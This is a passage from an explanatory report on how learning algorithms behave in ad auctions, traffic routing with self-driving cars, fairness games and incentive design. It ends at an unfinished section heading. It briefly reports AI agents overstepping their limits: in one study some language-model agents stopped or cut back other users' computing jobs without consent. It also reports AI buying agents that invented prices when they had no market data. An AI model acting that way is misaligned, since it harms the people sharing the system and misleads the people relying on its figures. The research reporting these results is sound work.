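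The researchers could not rule out that the buying platforms paid too little attention to these ads. The differences within companies fit that explanation. One platform cut its bids on one ad by about 30 per cent, which seems to have been enough, but raised them on another by 24 per cent in the first month. If the platform's technology had determined how fast it adjusted, its bids on different ads should have changed in more similar ways. A program that bids in milliseconds can therefore learn very slowly if nobody revises its strategy.

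Slow adjustment can be expensive. Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 a week and keeps buying the same number of ads after their price rises by 35 per cent. It pays an extra $4,200 if the price stays there for 12 weeks, or about $875 if the increase fades steadily over five weeks. The $4,200 may overstate what the advertiser could have saved by shading its bids better, because stronger competition may have caused part of the increase.

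Bidders who adjust slowly can also lead the seller to overestimate the gain from a rule change. In 2018, the agency Hearts & Science compared the two auction types on 15 websites for three weeks and found prices 59 per cent higher under first-price rules, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A website owner who relied on such a test would expect the gain to last, but much of it might disappear once bidders adjusted. Alcobendas and Zeithammer advise against judging auction rules by short tests for this reason.

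### How a seller can exploit a predictable learner

A bidder that keeps learning can still lose to a seller who knows how it learns. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied buyers who mostly choose the bid with the best total record so far, as many standard no-regret algorithms do.

In their main example, here with prices multiplied by four and the number of rounds set to 1,200, a seller offers one ad per round to a single buyer. The ad is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, at random. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price would earn the seller $1 a round on average, or $1,200 in total.

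The seller instead gives the ad away for the first 600 rounds and charges $4 for the rest. The buyer's response depends on what the ad is worth in that round:

- When it is worth $4, the buyer always buys, because it never loses by doing so.
- When it is worth $2, buying gains $2 in each free round and loses $2 in each later one. The total record stays positive until the last round, so the buyer keeps overpaying.
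- When it is worth $1, buying gains $1 in each free round and loses $3 in each later one. The record reaches zero after round 800, and the buyer stops.

The seller earns $4 in each of rounds 601 to 800 and in about half of the last 400 rounds. That comes to $1,600, a third more than the seller would earn with the best fixed price. By offering more options, the seller could collect nearly all of the $2,400 that the ads are worth to the buyer.

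The buyer still satisfies the no-regret guarantee. When the ad is worth $2, the buyer earned nothing over the whole period, and would also have earned nothing by always buying or never buying. The best plan was to buy while the ad was free and then stop, but the guarantee compares the buyer only with fixed actions. Braverman and colleagues designed a stricter algorithm that also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as if the ad were worth less. In the example, a buyer who values the ad at $2 would then regret not stopping when a buyer who values it at $1 did. Against this algorithm, the seller can earn no more than by charging the best fixed price.

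Giving ads away would look odd in a real auction, and the trick works only if the buyer considers bids above its value. But a seller can also gain by lowering the minimum price over time, even if the buyer never bids that high. Suppose the winner pays its own bid, and the minimum is $2 for the first 400 rounds and $1 after that. When the ad is worth $4, the buyer keeps bidding $2 to the end, even after $1 would win, because $2 bids have built up too good a record for $1 bids to overtake in the rounds left. The seller earns $1,400.

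The theory covers a single buyer, and Braverman and colleagues leave most questions about several competing buyers open. Real auctions can have only one buyer, though. For example, a new company may be the only advertiser bidding on its own name in a search engine, against a minimum price set by a formula the search engine does not publish.

### Why advertisers might mislead their own software

Advertisers who use bidding software have to tell it what an ad is worth to them, but reporting the true value isn't always their best strategy. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, simulated two no-regret bidding programs in repeated second-price auctions. The ad was worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to the other. After a short learning phase, the first user's program always won, as theory predicts, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

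The low price arose because the losing program had stopped learning. Once its rival always bid above 0.5, every bid it could make earned zero, so a bid of 0.5 did no better than a bid of 0.1. Its bids therefore stayed spread out, and they set the price the winner paid.

A user with a lower value can take advantage of this. Suppose the ad is worth 0.4 to one user and 0.5 to the other. If both give their programs their true values, the first user always loses. If the first user claims a value of 1 instead, that user's program wins nearly every auction at a price of about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 each time. The honest user then wins almost no auctions, despite valuing the ad more.

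Under first-price rules, the same lie would lose money, because the losing program usually learns to bid close to its full value and the winner has to pay about 0.5 for an ad worth 0.4. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that, for a large class of no-regret programs whose bids settle into a stable long-run pattern, users of first-price auctions gain nothing by misreporting. Economists have long recommended second-price auctions because they reward honest bids, so this result reverses the usual advice.

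The result holds when a single ad is for sale. With two ad spaces, one attracting half as many clicks as the other, users can also gain by misreporting under first-price rules. In the researchers' example, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates a little. The seller then gets 11 per cent of the value, compared with 31 per cent if both users are honest, and the users keep the other 89 per cent.

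Misreporting can also hurt everyone who does it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) returns to the case of two firms that choose how much to produce. If one firm tells its program that its costs are lower than they are, the program produces more and the rival's program cuts back, much as a follower responds to a leader. The firm's profit rises by 12.5 per cent in the paper's example. But the rival has the same incentive, and when both firms misreport, each earns 28 per cent less than if both had been honest, while customers benefit from the lower price.

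### When the seller loses

First-price auctions can also leave the seller permanently worse off, because buying platforms often pursue a different goal from the bidders in the first example. Advertisers give a platform a fixed budget and judge it by return on investment, the profit per dollar spent. An ad worth 8 returns 100 per cent if bought for 4 and 300 per cent if bought for 2. A bidder with this goal will accept winning less often to pay less for each ad.

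Bichler, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, worked out how such bidders should behave. Under second-price rules, they should still bid their full value. Under first-price rules with two bidders, values spread evenly from 0 to 10 and a minimum price of *r*, the equilibrium bid for a value of *v* is

$$\frac{v}{1+\ln(v/r)}$$

With a minimum price of 0.5, a bidder with a value of 8 bids about 2.1, compared with 4.0 for one that maximises profit. The seller earns about 1.8 on average, compared with 3.4 in a second-price auction. The loss shrinks with more competition, to only about 6 per cent with five bidders.

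Bidders can behave this way without knowing the formula. Bichler, Gupta and colleagues simulated three bidders using standard trial-and-error algorithms, each with access only to its own results. Over 10 million auctions, the bids moved close to the equilibrium, even when the bidders used different algorithms. Low revenue after a switch to first-price rules therefore doesn't prove that the bidding programs have learned to collude.

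Bidders could still collude. The researchers cite Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in which Q-learning bidders kept prices low in first-price auctions until the auctioneer began to reveal the winning bid. The new simulations assume that the market never changes, but real advertisers come and go and adjust their budgets.

Bids may not settle at all. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) cites earlier research in which bids kept cycling even among simple automated bidders, each set to reach a minimum return on its spending. In the first auctions for search advertising, which began in 1997 and used first-price rules, advertisers revised their bids as often as the system allowed, and prices also moved in rapid cycles, according to PPC Land. Google adopted a form of second-price auction for search ads in 2002 and left search out of its 2019 switch to first-price auctions.

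### What this means for small advertisers

Small advertisers now have less bid shading to do themselves. Many give a goal and some limits, such as a budget, to software that sets each bid for them. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) reports strong adoption of these services, which may belong to the advertising platform or to another company.

When an advertiser hands over its bidding, someone else determines how fast it adapts to new auction rules. The Xandr results suggest that a tool from the company running the auction may adjust fastest. But that company may earn more when advertisers pay more, so its tool may not always serve them best. An advertiser could check whether its price per ad jumps after an announced change, and ask when the provider last revised the strategy for the advertiser's older campaigns.

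None of these field studies compares small advertisers who bid by hand with those who use automated bidding. Goke and colleagues divided bidders in the 2017 switch by size. Prices rose most for the smallest bidders, less for the largest, and least for medium-sized ones, so size alone does not explain who adjusted well. Most of these bidders were also buying platforms, so a small bidder in this study is not necessarily a small advertiser.

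In May 2026, conventional automated buyers paid an average of $6.95 per thousand ads and AI buying agents paid $6.13, according to DataBeat figures reported by PPC Land. The agents took part in 86 per cent fewer auctions, so they may have been buying different ads, and the data do not show whether those ads led to sales. AI agents can also introduce new errors. Some had been inventing prices when they had no market data, so in July 2026 the industry body IAB Tech Lab added a field to its technical standard that records where a price came from.

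## How do people fare when AI agents around them are rewarded for their own results?

In advertising auctions, software mostly bids against other software, but self-driving cars would share the road with people who never chose to deal with them. In simulations, cars that learn to shorten only their own trips save about 4 per cent of their travel time, while human drivers lose about 1 or 2 per cent. Rewarding the cars partly for not delaying others reduces this harm, but giving others too much weight can make the average trip longer. All the people in these studies, and in related work on simple games and AI assistants, are simulated, so the findings depend on how researchers assume people behave.

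### How the simulations model drivers and cars

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in the small Hungarian town of Csömör. Each driver makes the same trip every day and can choose from three routes. After each trip, the driver updates an estimate of how long the chosen route takes:

$$\text{new estimate} = 0.8 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.2 \times \text{latest trip}$$

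A driver who expected a 10-minute trip and took 15 minutes will expect 11 next time. At this learning rate, the gap between the estimate and the true time halves after about three trips. Drivers usually take the route they expect to be fastest, but sometimes choose another.

After 1,000 simulated days, the researchers turned 377 of the drivers into self-driving cars. Each car had its own Q-learning program, which used a neural network instead of a table. People stopped learning for 3,000 days while the cars trained, and then both groups learned for another 2,000 days.

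The cars are the slow learners here, since 3,000 days of commuting is more than eight years. A company could train them in simulation first, as with pricing algorithms, but it would need a realistic model of how people drive.

### Six rewards for the same cars

Akman and colleagues ran the simulation with six different rewards. The table shows how average travel times changed compared with the period before the cars arrived.

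| What the reward encouraged | Cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish:** a short trip for the car itself | −4.6% | +0.70% | −1.0% |
| **Social:** short trips for itself and everyone | −4.2% | +0.66% | −0.9% |
| **Collaborative:** short trips for itself and other self-driving cars | −4.3% | +0.71% | −0.9% |
| **Competitive:** a short trip for itself, long ones for people | −4.6% | +0.75% | −0.9% |
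| **Altruistic:** short trips for everyone on average | +23.1% | −0.27% | +7.1% |
| **Malicious:** long trips for people | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The four rewards that included the car's own travel time had almost the same effect. The cars filled the best routes, and some people moved to slower ones. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the small differences between these four rewards may not mean much.

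The altruistic reward made traffic worse, probably because it was hard to learn from. One car's route barely changes the average travel time of hundreds of vehicles, so the program gets little indication of whether it chose well.

The simulated people were still learning at the end of the simulation, so their losses did not arise only because the researchers had frozen their behaviour. The malicious cars did more harm once people could respond, so adapting did not always protect them. All the simulated people learned at the same rate, so the study does not show whether faster or slower learners would have lost more.

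### When people adapt and everyone loses

People's adaptation mattered much more in a smaller simulation. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulated 22 drivers choosing between a short road and a longer one that has priority. The average trip lasts 53 seconds if everyone takes the short road and 66 seconds if everyone takes the long one, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

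The researchers replaced ten drivers with self-driving cars and tested seven learning algorithms. Only two settled on a consistent choice within 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily commuting. When the traffic started on the short road and people did not adapt, average trips under those two algorithms ended at 54 and 57 seconds. When people did adapt, the averages rose to 72 and 70 seconds, and human drivers' trips lengthened from 51 and 56 seconds to 78 and 74.

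This result depends heavily on how people were assumed to behave. They "adapted" by switching to the other road with 10 per cent probability. A few drivers on the priority road can delay everyone on the short road, which gives the cars a reason to switch too. Real drivers might notice that the short road was usually faster and go back to it. Psarou and colleagues say that no accurate model of human route choice exists.

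The cars that never settled sometimes helped human drivers. When everyone started on the long road, these cars took about 78 to 84 seconds, but human drivers' trips shortened from 66 seconds to about 61. When everyone started on the short road, both groups did worse.

### Charging each car for the delay it causes

A more precise social reward counts only the delay that each car causes, known as its marginal cost. To measure it, researchers simulate a day's traffic, then simulate the same day again without that car and compare everyone else's travel times. The car's reward is

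$$-\,\text{own travel time} \;-\; \beta \times \text{total delay to everyone else}$$

Suppose a car can take a main road in 600 seconds and delay others by 900 seconds in total, or take a side street in 660 seconds and delay them by 200. A car rewarded only for its own travel time takes the main road. If the reward also subtracts the delay to others, weighted by β = 0.1, the main road scores −690 and the side street −680, so the car takes the side street. This reward works like a congestion toll that only the cars' software has to account for.

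Psarou and Gaweł (2025) found in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this approach shortened trips for both the autonomous vehicles and traffic as a whole. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested it on the road networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France.

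The Ingolstadt simulation had 1,035 vehicles. People learned for 300 days, after which the researchers froze their behaviour and replaced 40 per cent of them with self-driving cars. The cars trained for 10,000 days. The table shows how travel times over the next 100 days differed from those before the cars arrived. For cars that had the social reward, β was 0.1.

| Cars with the social reward | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everyone | Extra simulations |
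|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% | – |
| **All** | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% | 4.1 million |
| **The 40% with most influence** | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% | 2.5 million |
| **The 10% with most influence** | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% | 1.2 million |

On a 20-minute trip, a human driver would lose about 20 seconds if the AI cars were rewarded only for their own results, and 13 seconds if they all had the social reward. The cars' own results also improved slightly with the social reward, but by much less than they varied between runs, so the safer conclusion is that the reward did not worsen them on average.

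The researchers gave only some cars the social reward to save computing time. Measuring every car's marginal cost takes one extra simulation per car per day, or more than four million in total. They ranked the cars by how much total travel time varied with each car's choice of route, a step that itself took 800,000 simulations. Giving the social reward to the top 40 per cent kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

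The cars with the social reward may be worse off because they help others. When only the most influential 10 per cent had it, their trips were 0.2 per cent longer than before the switch to self-driving cars, while the selfish cars' trips were 4.2 per cent shorter. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because influential cars may have had less to gain anyway. Still, an owner might reasonably prefer that other people's cars had the social reward.

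When the researchers doubled β, the weight a car puts on others' time, to 0.2, human drivers gained only another 0.1 percentage points, while the cars lost 1.3 points and traffic as a whole lost 0.5. The overall loss is surprising, because a car that counted everyone's time equally would have a β of 1.

The main weakness of this study is that only the machines learn, while the human drivers never change their behavior. In the laboratory markets, people learned and the algorithms stayed the same. Real drivers would probably respond when the machine-driven cars changed routes, which could change the result.

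### When altruistic cars make the average trip longer

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, worked out what happens when people have fully adjusted. In their model, people always take the fastest route available to them, while the cars try to minimise total travel time. With a standard formula for how traffic slows a road, the effect depends on the network:

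- The average trip gets no longer if the cars merely replace some of the people on each route, without pushing people onto other routes.
- It stays the same if all routes would take equally long when empty.
- It can get longer if the cars move to a slow road that people avoid, and people then change routes to use the space this frees.

Yi and Wei give an example of the last case. A direct road takes 18.3 minutes when empty (if the units are minutes), and people's usual routes take 13.9. A car that takes the direct road adds 4.41 minutes to its own trip but saves the others at least 4.89 minutes in total if nobody else changes route, so an altruistic car will take it. But people then change routes until the total saving is only 4.38 minutes, slightly less than the car lost.

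The formulas in the example give these average times in minutes if 4 per cent of vehicles are altruistic cars:

| | Human drivers | Altruistic cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the cars arrive** | 13.89 | – | 13.89 |
| **Before people change routes** | 13.57 | 18.34 | 13.76 |
| **After people change routes** | 13.72 | 18.34 | 13.90 |

Human drivers gain throughout, but this leaves the self-driving cars' passengers worse off. The average trip becomes about 1 per cent shorter at first, then ends up slightly longer than before the cars arrived. A simulation in which human drivers never adapt would show the improvement but not the reversal. How long the improvement lasts depends on how fast people learn, which the model does not include.

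Central control of the cars would not be enough to solve this problem. Yi and Wei prove that a controller who takes people's routes as given reaches the same result if each extra vehicle slows a road at least as much as the one before. A controller who predicted how people would respond could do better by keeping the cars off the direct road, much as a leader does in a Stackelberg game.

### Human-like learners in simple games

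People may differ from AI agents in what they want as well as in how fast they learn. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* tested this by having simulated people and AI agents use Q-learning with the same learning rate. But the simulated people judged results against a reference point and weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

The AI agents had no clear overall advantage. The simulated learners never did better than the AI agents in a game that resembled the earlier choice of a common technical standard, with each player preferring a different option. The learners did better than the agents in a one-off game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

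The simulated person's reference point sometimes decided the outcome. In another one-off game, two players could earn 3 each by trusting each other or 1 each by playing safe. Pairs of AI agents played safe. A simulated person and an AI agent trusted each other when the person's reference point was either player's recent earnings, but played safe when it was the person's own estimate of what the game was worth.

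The study also included simulated people who knew the payoffs and never learned. In the game with two preferred options, they got their way against learners because every learner eventually gave in. But when two of these simulated people played each other, both insisted on their own option and earned nothing.

### Agents that refuse unfair offers

An agent rewarded only for its own immediate results will accept a bad offer if the alternative is nothing. People who deal with such agents may then learn to make bad offers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that refuse bad offers.

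In the model, a proposer offers a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The 100 simulated people in each role tend to copy others who earn more. The AI agents follow fixed rules and never learn.

Suppose all the people accept any offer, while *M* agents refuse a tenth. A proposer who offers a tenth keeps 0.9 when the receiver accepts, so low offers pay better on average only if

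$$0.9 \times \frac{100}{100+M} > 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad M < 80$$

Song and colleagues found that about 58 strict AI receivers were enough to make fair behaviour the norm when people almost always copied higher earners. That number is below 80, probably because the model also allows rare random changes over a very long period. The result does not show how long the shift would take.

AI proposers that always offered half had no effect under these conditions, because people could accept any offer and still get half from them. But about eight AI proposers were enough to have an effect if they offered half only to receivers who would refuse less than half, since this gave people a reason to become stricter. The researchers assumed that these agents could predict every receiver's response perfectly, which real agents could not do.

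The result depends heavily on how people are assumed to learn. When people paid little attention to earnings and copied others almost at random, a single strict AI receiver was enough.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

AI agents can also serve people poorly when each works for a different person, even if nobody trains them to be selfish. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent serving all the users. It tested up to five language models on 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

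The single agent generally achieved more for the group than the teams did. With a shared computing budget, teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible total, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. In group orders and bookings, the single agent met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams.

Selfishness does not seem to be the main reason. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In group orders, agents often completed checkout before reading messages from the others. GPT and Qwen agents did act at others' expense, though, stopping or cutting back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this.

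The users were scripted and the models did not learn during the tests, so the results do not depend on assumptions about how people learn. But they cannot show whether real users would notice the problems and give their agents better instructions.

Simple rule changes helped teams of agents. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders and bookings in which Opus 5 teams had failed, 46 per cent succeeded with no changes, and 73 per cent succeeded when agents had to read their messages before checking out. Teams of four and eight that shared a computing budget outperformed the single agent once they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable work first. But when agents belong to different people, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead.

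## How often should an incentive scheme change when its participants learn at different speeds?

In the traffic studies, the cars' rewards stayed the same while cars and drivers adapted. Real tolls, fees and taxes also change, because whoever sets them learns from the results and revises them. Participants adapt to a scheme that is rarely revised, but a rule-setter who revises it faster than they adapt ends up adapting to them. When people and machines share a scheme, the same schedule can be slow enough for the machines to adapt to the rule-setter, yet so fast that the rule-setter adapts to the people. Making small changes and correcting mistakes quickly makes this easier to manage, but researchers have not yet tested a solution on people and machines together.

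### When the rule-setter leads and when it follows

Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers rewrite their messages once a week. By the time the spammers count their clicks, the filter has changed. Their best message is one that still gets through after the company has retrained the filter on it, so the spammers lead and the company follows. If the company left the same filter in place for months, spammers would tailor their messages to it, and the company would lead.

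*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) proves that this pattern holds more generally. The paper studies decision-makers who use a statistical model to judge people, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by opening extra credit cards. Earlier research mostly assumed that applicants respond at once, which makes the bank the leader. When both sides learn, the side that updates less often becomes the leader if the difference is large enough.

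The proof requires the applicants to be no-regret learners. When they lead, they need a stronger guarantee than the usual one, because their regret must account for how the bank would have reacted to a different action. Some people do seem to anticipate an algorithm's reactions. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who occasionally logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and logged back on.

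### When both sides gain if participants lead

In one of the study's examples, a decision-maker predicts an outcome from measurements that participants can inflate. Take a single measurement that deserves a weight of 1 if everyone is honest. If everyone inflates it by μ, the most accurate weight falls, and each participant's predicted outcome rises by the inflation times the new weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1+\mu^2}, \qquad \text{participants' gain} = \frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2}$$

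If participants can inflate the measurement by up to 2, the two orders of play give these results:

| | Decision-maker leads | Participants lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Inflation** | 2 | 1 |
| **Weight on the measurement** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Participants' gain** | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Extra prediction error** | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker leads, participants take the weight as given and inflate the measurement as much as they can. The decision-maker expects this and gives the measurement little weight. When participants lead, they inflate by only 1, because inflating further would lower the weight too much. Both sides are then better off than when the decision-maker leads. If participants could inflate by no more than 1, it would make no difference who led.

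Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for a common method of making yes-or-no predictions. Neither side does worse when participants lead, and in some simulations both do better.

This is a weak reason for a bank to update its model every day. The example treats all applicants as one player, but the weight depends on what everyone does, so a single applicant who held back would get a lower score. Applicants would probably need to coordinate to hold back, as with the drivers. In the example, the decision-maker also cannot subtract the average inflation, which would be an obvious remedy.

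Whether it is better to lead or to follow also depends on what the two sides want. If one side gains exactly what the other loses, following is never worse than leading, so a company fighting spam has good reason to update quickly. But a city that wants drivers to change their habits has reason to adjust its toll less often, because a toll that kept changing in response to traffic would give them nothing stable to adapt to.

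### One schedule for two groups

The theorem covers one group whose speed the decision-maker can measure. Suppose instead that a fee applies to people and machines with the same half-lives as in the earlier example, 30 days and one day. (Real machines can be much slower, as the advertising auction switches showed.) If the fee changes every *T* days and a group's half-life is *h* days, the average share of the latest change to which the group has yet to adjust is

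$$\frac{h}{T\ln 2}\left(1-2^{-T/h}\right)$$

| Time between changes | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| **7 days** | 92% | 20% |
| **30 days** | 72% | 5% |
| **90 days** | 42% | 2% |
| **180 days** | 24% | Under 1% |

When the rules change weekly, machines have almost finished adjusting to each change before the next one, but people have barely begun. The rule-setter can therefore underestimate the effect of a change. Suppose each group accounts for half of the eventual response to a higher fee. After a week, machines have made 99 per cent of their adjustment and people 15 per cent, so the rule-setter sees only 57 per cent of the final effect. If it mistakes this for the whole effect, it will conclude that the increase should have been 1.75 times as large to achieve the intended result. If it then raises the fee again, people will still be responding to the first increase.

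The table includes only the gap opened by the latest change, and leftover gaps from earlier changes can add up. If a fee rises by £1 every 30 days, people eventually behave, on average, as if it were £1.44 lower than it is. The average gap is also £1.44 if the fee rises by £6 every 180 days. For the same total change, making changes less often does not reduce the average gap. Small steps may even be better, because they avoid the largest gaps. If a participant's loss grows with the square of the gap, the £6 steps cause about twice as much loss as the £1 steps.

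The case for infrequent changes is stronger when each revision means starting again, as with a new fee structure. But a schedule slow enough for people also gives machines months to exploit any flaw. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 shopkeepers who each lose £433 whenever it redesigns its fees, as in the earlier example. Once a year, on average, a seller's software also discovers a loophole, such as splitting orders to collect a rebate several times, and this costs the marketplace £10,000 a day until the next redesign. If discoveries come at random times, the average wait is half the interval, so the yearly cost in pounds is

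$$433{,}000 \times \frac{365}{T} + 10{,}000 \times \frac{T}{2}$$

The cost is lowest, at about £1.8 million, when the marketplace redesigns its fees every 178 days. If it could close each loophole within a week without changing what ordinary sellers pay, the loopholes would cost £70,000 a year. The marketplace could then redesign its fees once a year, for a total cost of about £0.5 million. These figures are invented, but a rule-setter should probably keep urgent repairs separate from regular revisions.

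### A simulated tax year

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) tested update frequency directly. They simulated 100 workers, each played by a language model that chose how many hours to work. Another model acted as the planner, setting income tax rates at the start of each tax year to raise welfare. The table compares the planner's results with the best welfare a leader could achieve.

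| Steps in a tax year | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|
| **8** | 62.3% |
| **16** | 64.9% |
| **64** | 84.9% |
| **128** | 90.0% |
| **256** | 90.0% |

With short tax years, the planner judged each tax before workers had finished responding to it. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to new tax rates, so making the tax year longer than 128 steps brought no further gain.

However, the planner had no fixed deadline. The simulation with 8-step tax years lasted 310 steps and those with the two longest tax years lasted 6,000, so the planner made between about 23 and 47 tax changes in each. In 310 steps, it could have completed only two 128-step years. All the workers also used the same language model, so the simulations had no distinct fast and slow groups.

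### Estimating what participants want

A rule-setter could respond to differences in speed by learning more from each change. Methods for revising incentives while learning about the participants go by the name of adaptive incentive design. Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, describe a planner who knows what it wants participants to do but not what they want themselves. In each round, the planner does the following:

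1. It announces an incentive and observes the response.
2. It compares the response with its prediction and corrects its estimate of the participants' preferences.
3. It chooses the incentive that would produce the desired response if the new estimate were right.

The method assumes either that participants reach a Nash equilibrium before the next change, which amounts to instant learning, or that they follow a learning rule whose form the planner knows. The second assumption allows for slow learning, but the planner has to account for it in its predictions.

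In one simulation, a regulator tried to move two firms' prices to 5 and 7. Prices reached these targets almost immediately, but the regulator's estimates of the firms' preferences took much longer to become accurate, because the regulator could learn little from prices that had stopped moving. The regulator could also steer prices without knowing how the firms learned, although the theory does not guarantee this.

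A planner learns most when incentives keep varying. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a method that deliberately varies incentives, with smaller variations over time. This would be hard on slow learners, who could spend months adjusting to experiments. The method also assumes that participants reach equilibrium after every change, and *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) similarly assumes that they give their best response each time.

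### Anticipating the next learning step

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, do not assume that participants have finished learning. Their planner predicts how each learner will change its behaviour in the next step, and adjusts rewards and punishments so that this step raises total welfare. In simplified form, the predicted gain is

$$\sum_i \eta_i \times \left(\text{slope of learner } i\text{'s reward}\right) \times \left(\text{slope of total welfare}\right)$$

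Here η*ᵢ* is learner *i*'s learning rate, and each slope measures the effect of a small change in that learner's behaviour. The formula gives slow learners less weight. If a person learns at a thirtieth of a machine's rate, the planner has a thirtieth as much reason to influence the person, even if both matter equally to total welfare. The planner looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't account for the fact that the person might respond just as strongly in the end.

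This problem did not arise in the experiments, where the planner and both learners normally used the same learning rate. The learners played each of three games for 4,000 rounds. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other also cooperates. The table shows how often both players cooperated at the end.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
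|---|---|---|---|
| **No planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **Planner with exact values** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **4,000 rounds after the planner stopped** | 0.5% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| **Planner that had to estimate values** | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In Stag Hunt, cooperation survived without the planner because it was already a Nash equilibrium. A temporary scheme is enough in such cases, and once it ends, slow learners have no further changes to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner had to stay, but it gave out less and less over time. It first rewarded cooperation and later threatened to punish defection, which had become rare.

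Yang, Wang and colleagues extended this idea to more complex simulations in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their designer revises the incentives after every learning step, but judges each revision by what the agents do after they have learned from it. To calculate this effect, the designer needs access to the agents' internal settings and the direction of their next update. Yang and colleagues note that a designer could instead build models of the agents from their observed behaviour.

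Waiting one learning step before judging a payment made a large difference in one game. Two of five agents had to pull a lever, at a cost of 1 each, so that the other three could leave a room and earn 10 each. Yang and colleagues' designer, which waited, learned to pay two agents just over 1 each to pull the lever. A designer using ordinary trial and error almost always failed because it judged each payment by results from the same round, before the agents had learned to respond.

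A designer that looks one step ahead can still be too short-sighted. In a simulated economy where agents had already learned to work without taxes, the designer set taxes to maximise productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. By round 1,300, it had found taxes that made incomes nearly equal, and the combined score jumped. Agents then learned that earning more no longer paid, and productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point around round 8,900. The designer changed the taxes, and productivity recovered. In a real economy, people would have lived through the collapse. The simulated agents also shared one set of learned settings, so none could learn more slowly than the others.

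### Adjusting incentives while play goes on

*Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a "design-and-play" method that also changes incentives in every round without waiting for participants to settle. The designer estimates how a change in incentives would shift the eventual equilibrium, using current behaviour as a stand-in for that equilibrium. The estimate is poor at first and improves as participants approach equilibrium.

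The method works because the designer's steps shrink faster than the participants' steps. In the main theorem, the step sizes in round *k* are proportional to

$$\text{designer: } \frac{1}{k+1}, \qquad \text{participants: } \frac{1}{(k+1)^{2/3}}$$

By round 999, the designer's steps are a thousandth of their original size and the participants' steps are a hundredth. The designer has slowed ten times as much as the participants, although both still update once per round. A rule-setter can therefore update often with a low learning rate. A toll, for example, might change every month by steadily smaller amounts.

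Liu and colleagues tested the method on an emissions tax for 100 simulated firms. It took 2.1 seconds of computing time and 813 tax changes. Two methods that let the firms settle before each change took 11.3 and 71.6 seconds, but needed only 626 and 519 changes. The method is faster on a computer because letting the simulated firms settle takes up most of the computing time. But a government that used it on real firms would have to change the tax 813 times.

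The theorem also requires that participants' learning rates differ only by fixed factors that suit the structure of the game, and that all the rates shrink on the same schedule. These are strong assumptions, and nothing suggests that commuters or shopkeepers learn this way.

Other methods require less knowledge of how participants learn, but the designer still has to adjust incentives more slowly than participants learn. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) and *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) both assume this in their proofs, although in the second the designer does not know the participants' learning rule at all. If people and machines share a scheme, the designer would presumably have to adjust it more slowly than the slowest people who matter to the result can learn.

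In one version of Zrnic and colleagues' model, participants don't have to finish adjusting to one change before the next, provided that they continue from where they left off and make enough progress each time. The decision-maker's changes also have to get smaller over time.

### An institution trained on machines and tested on people

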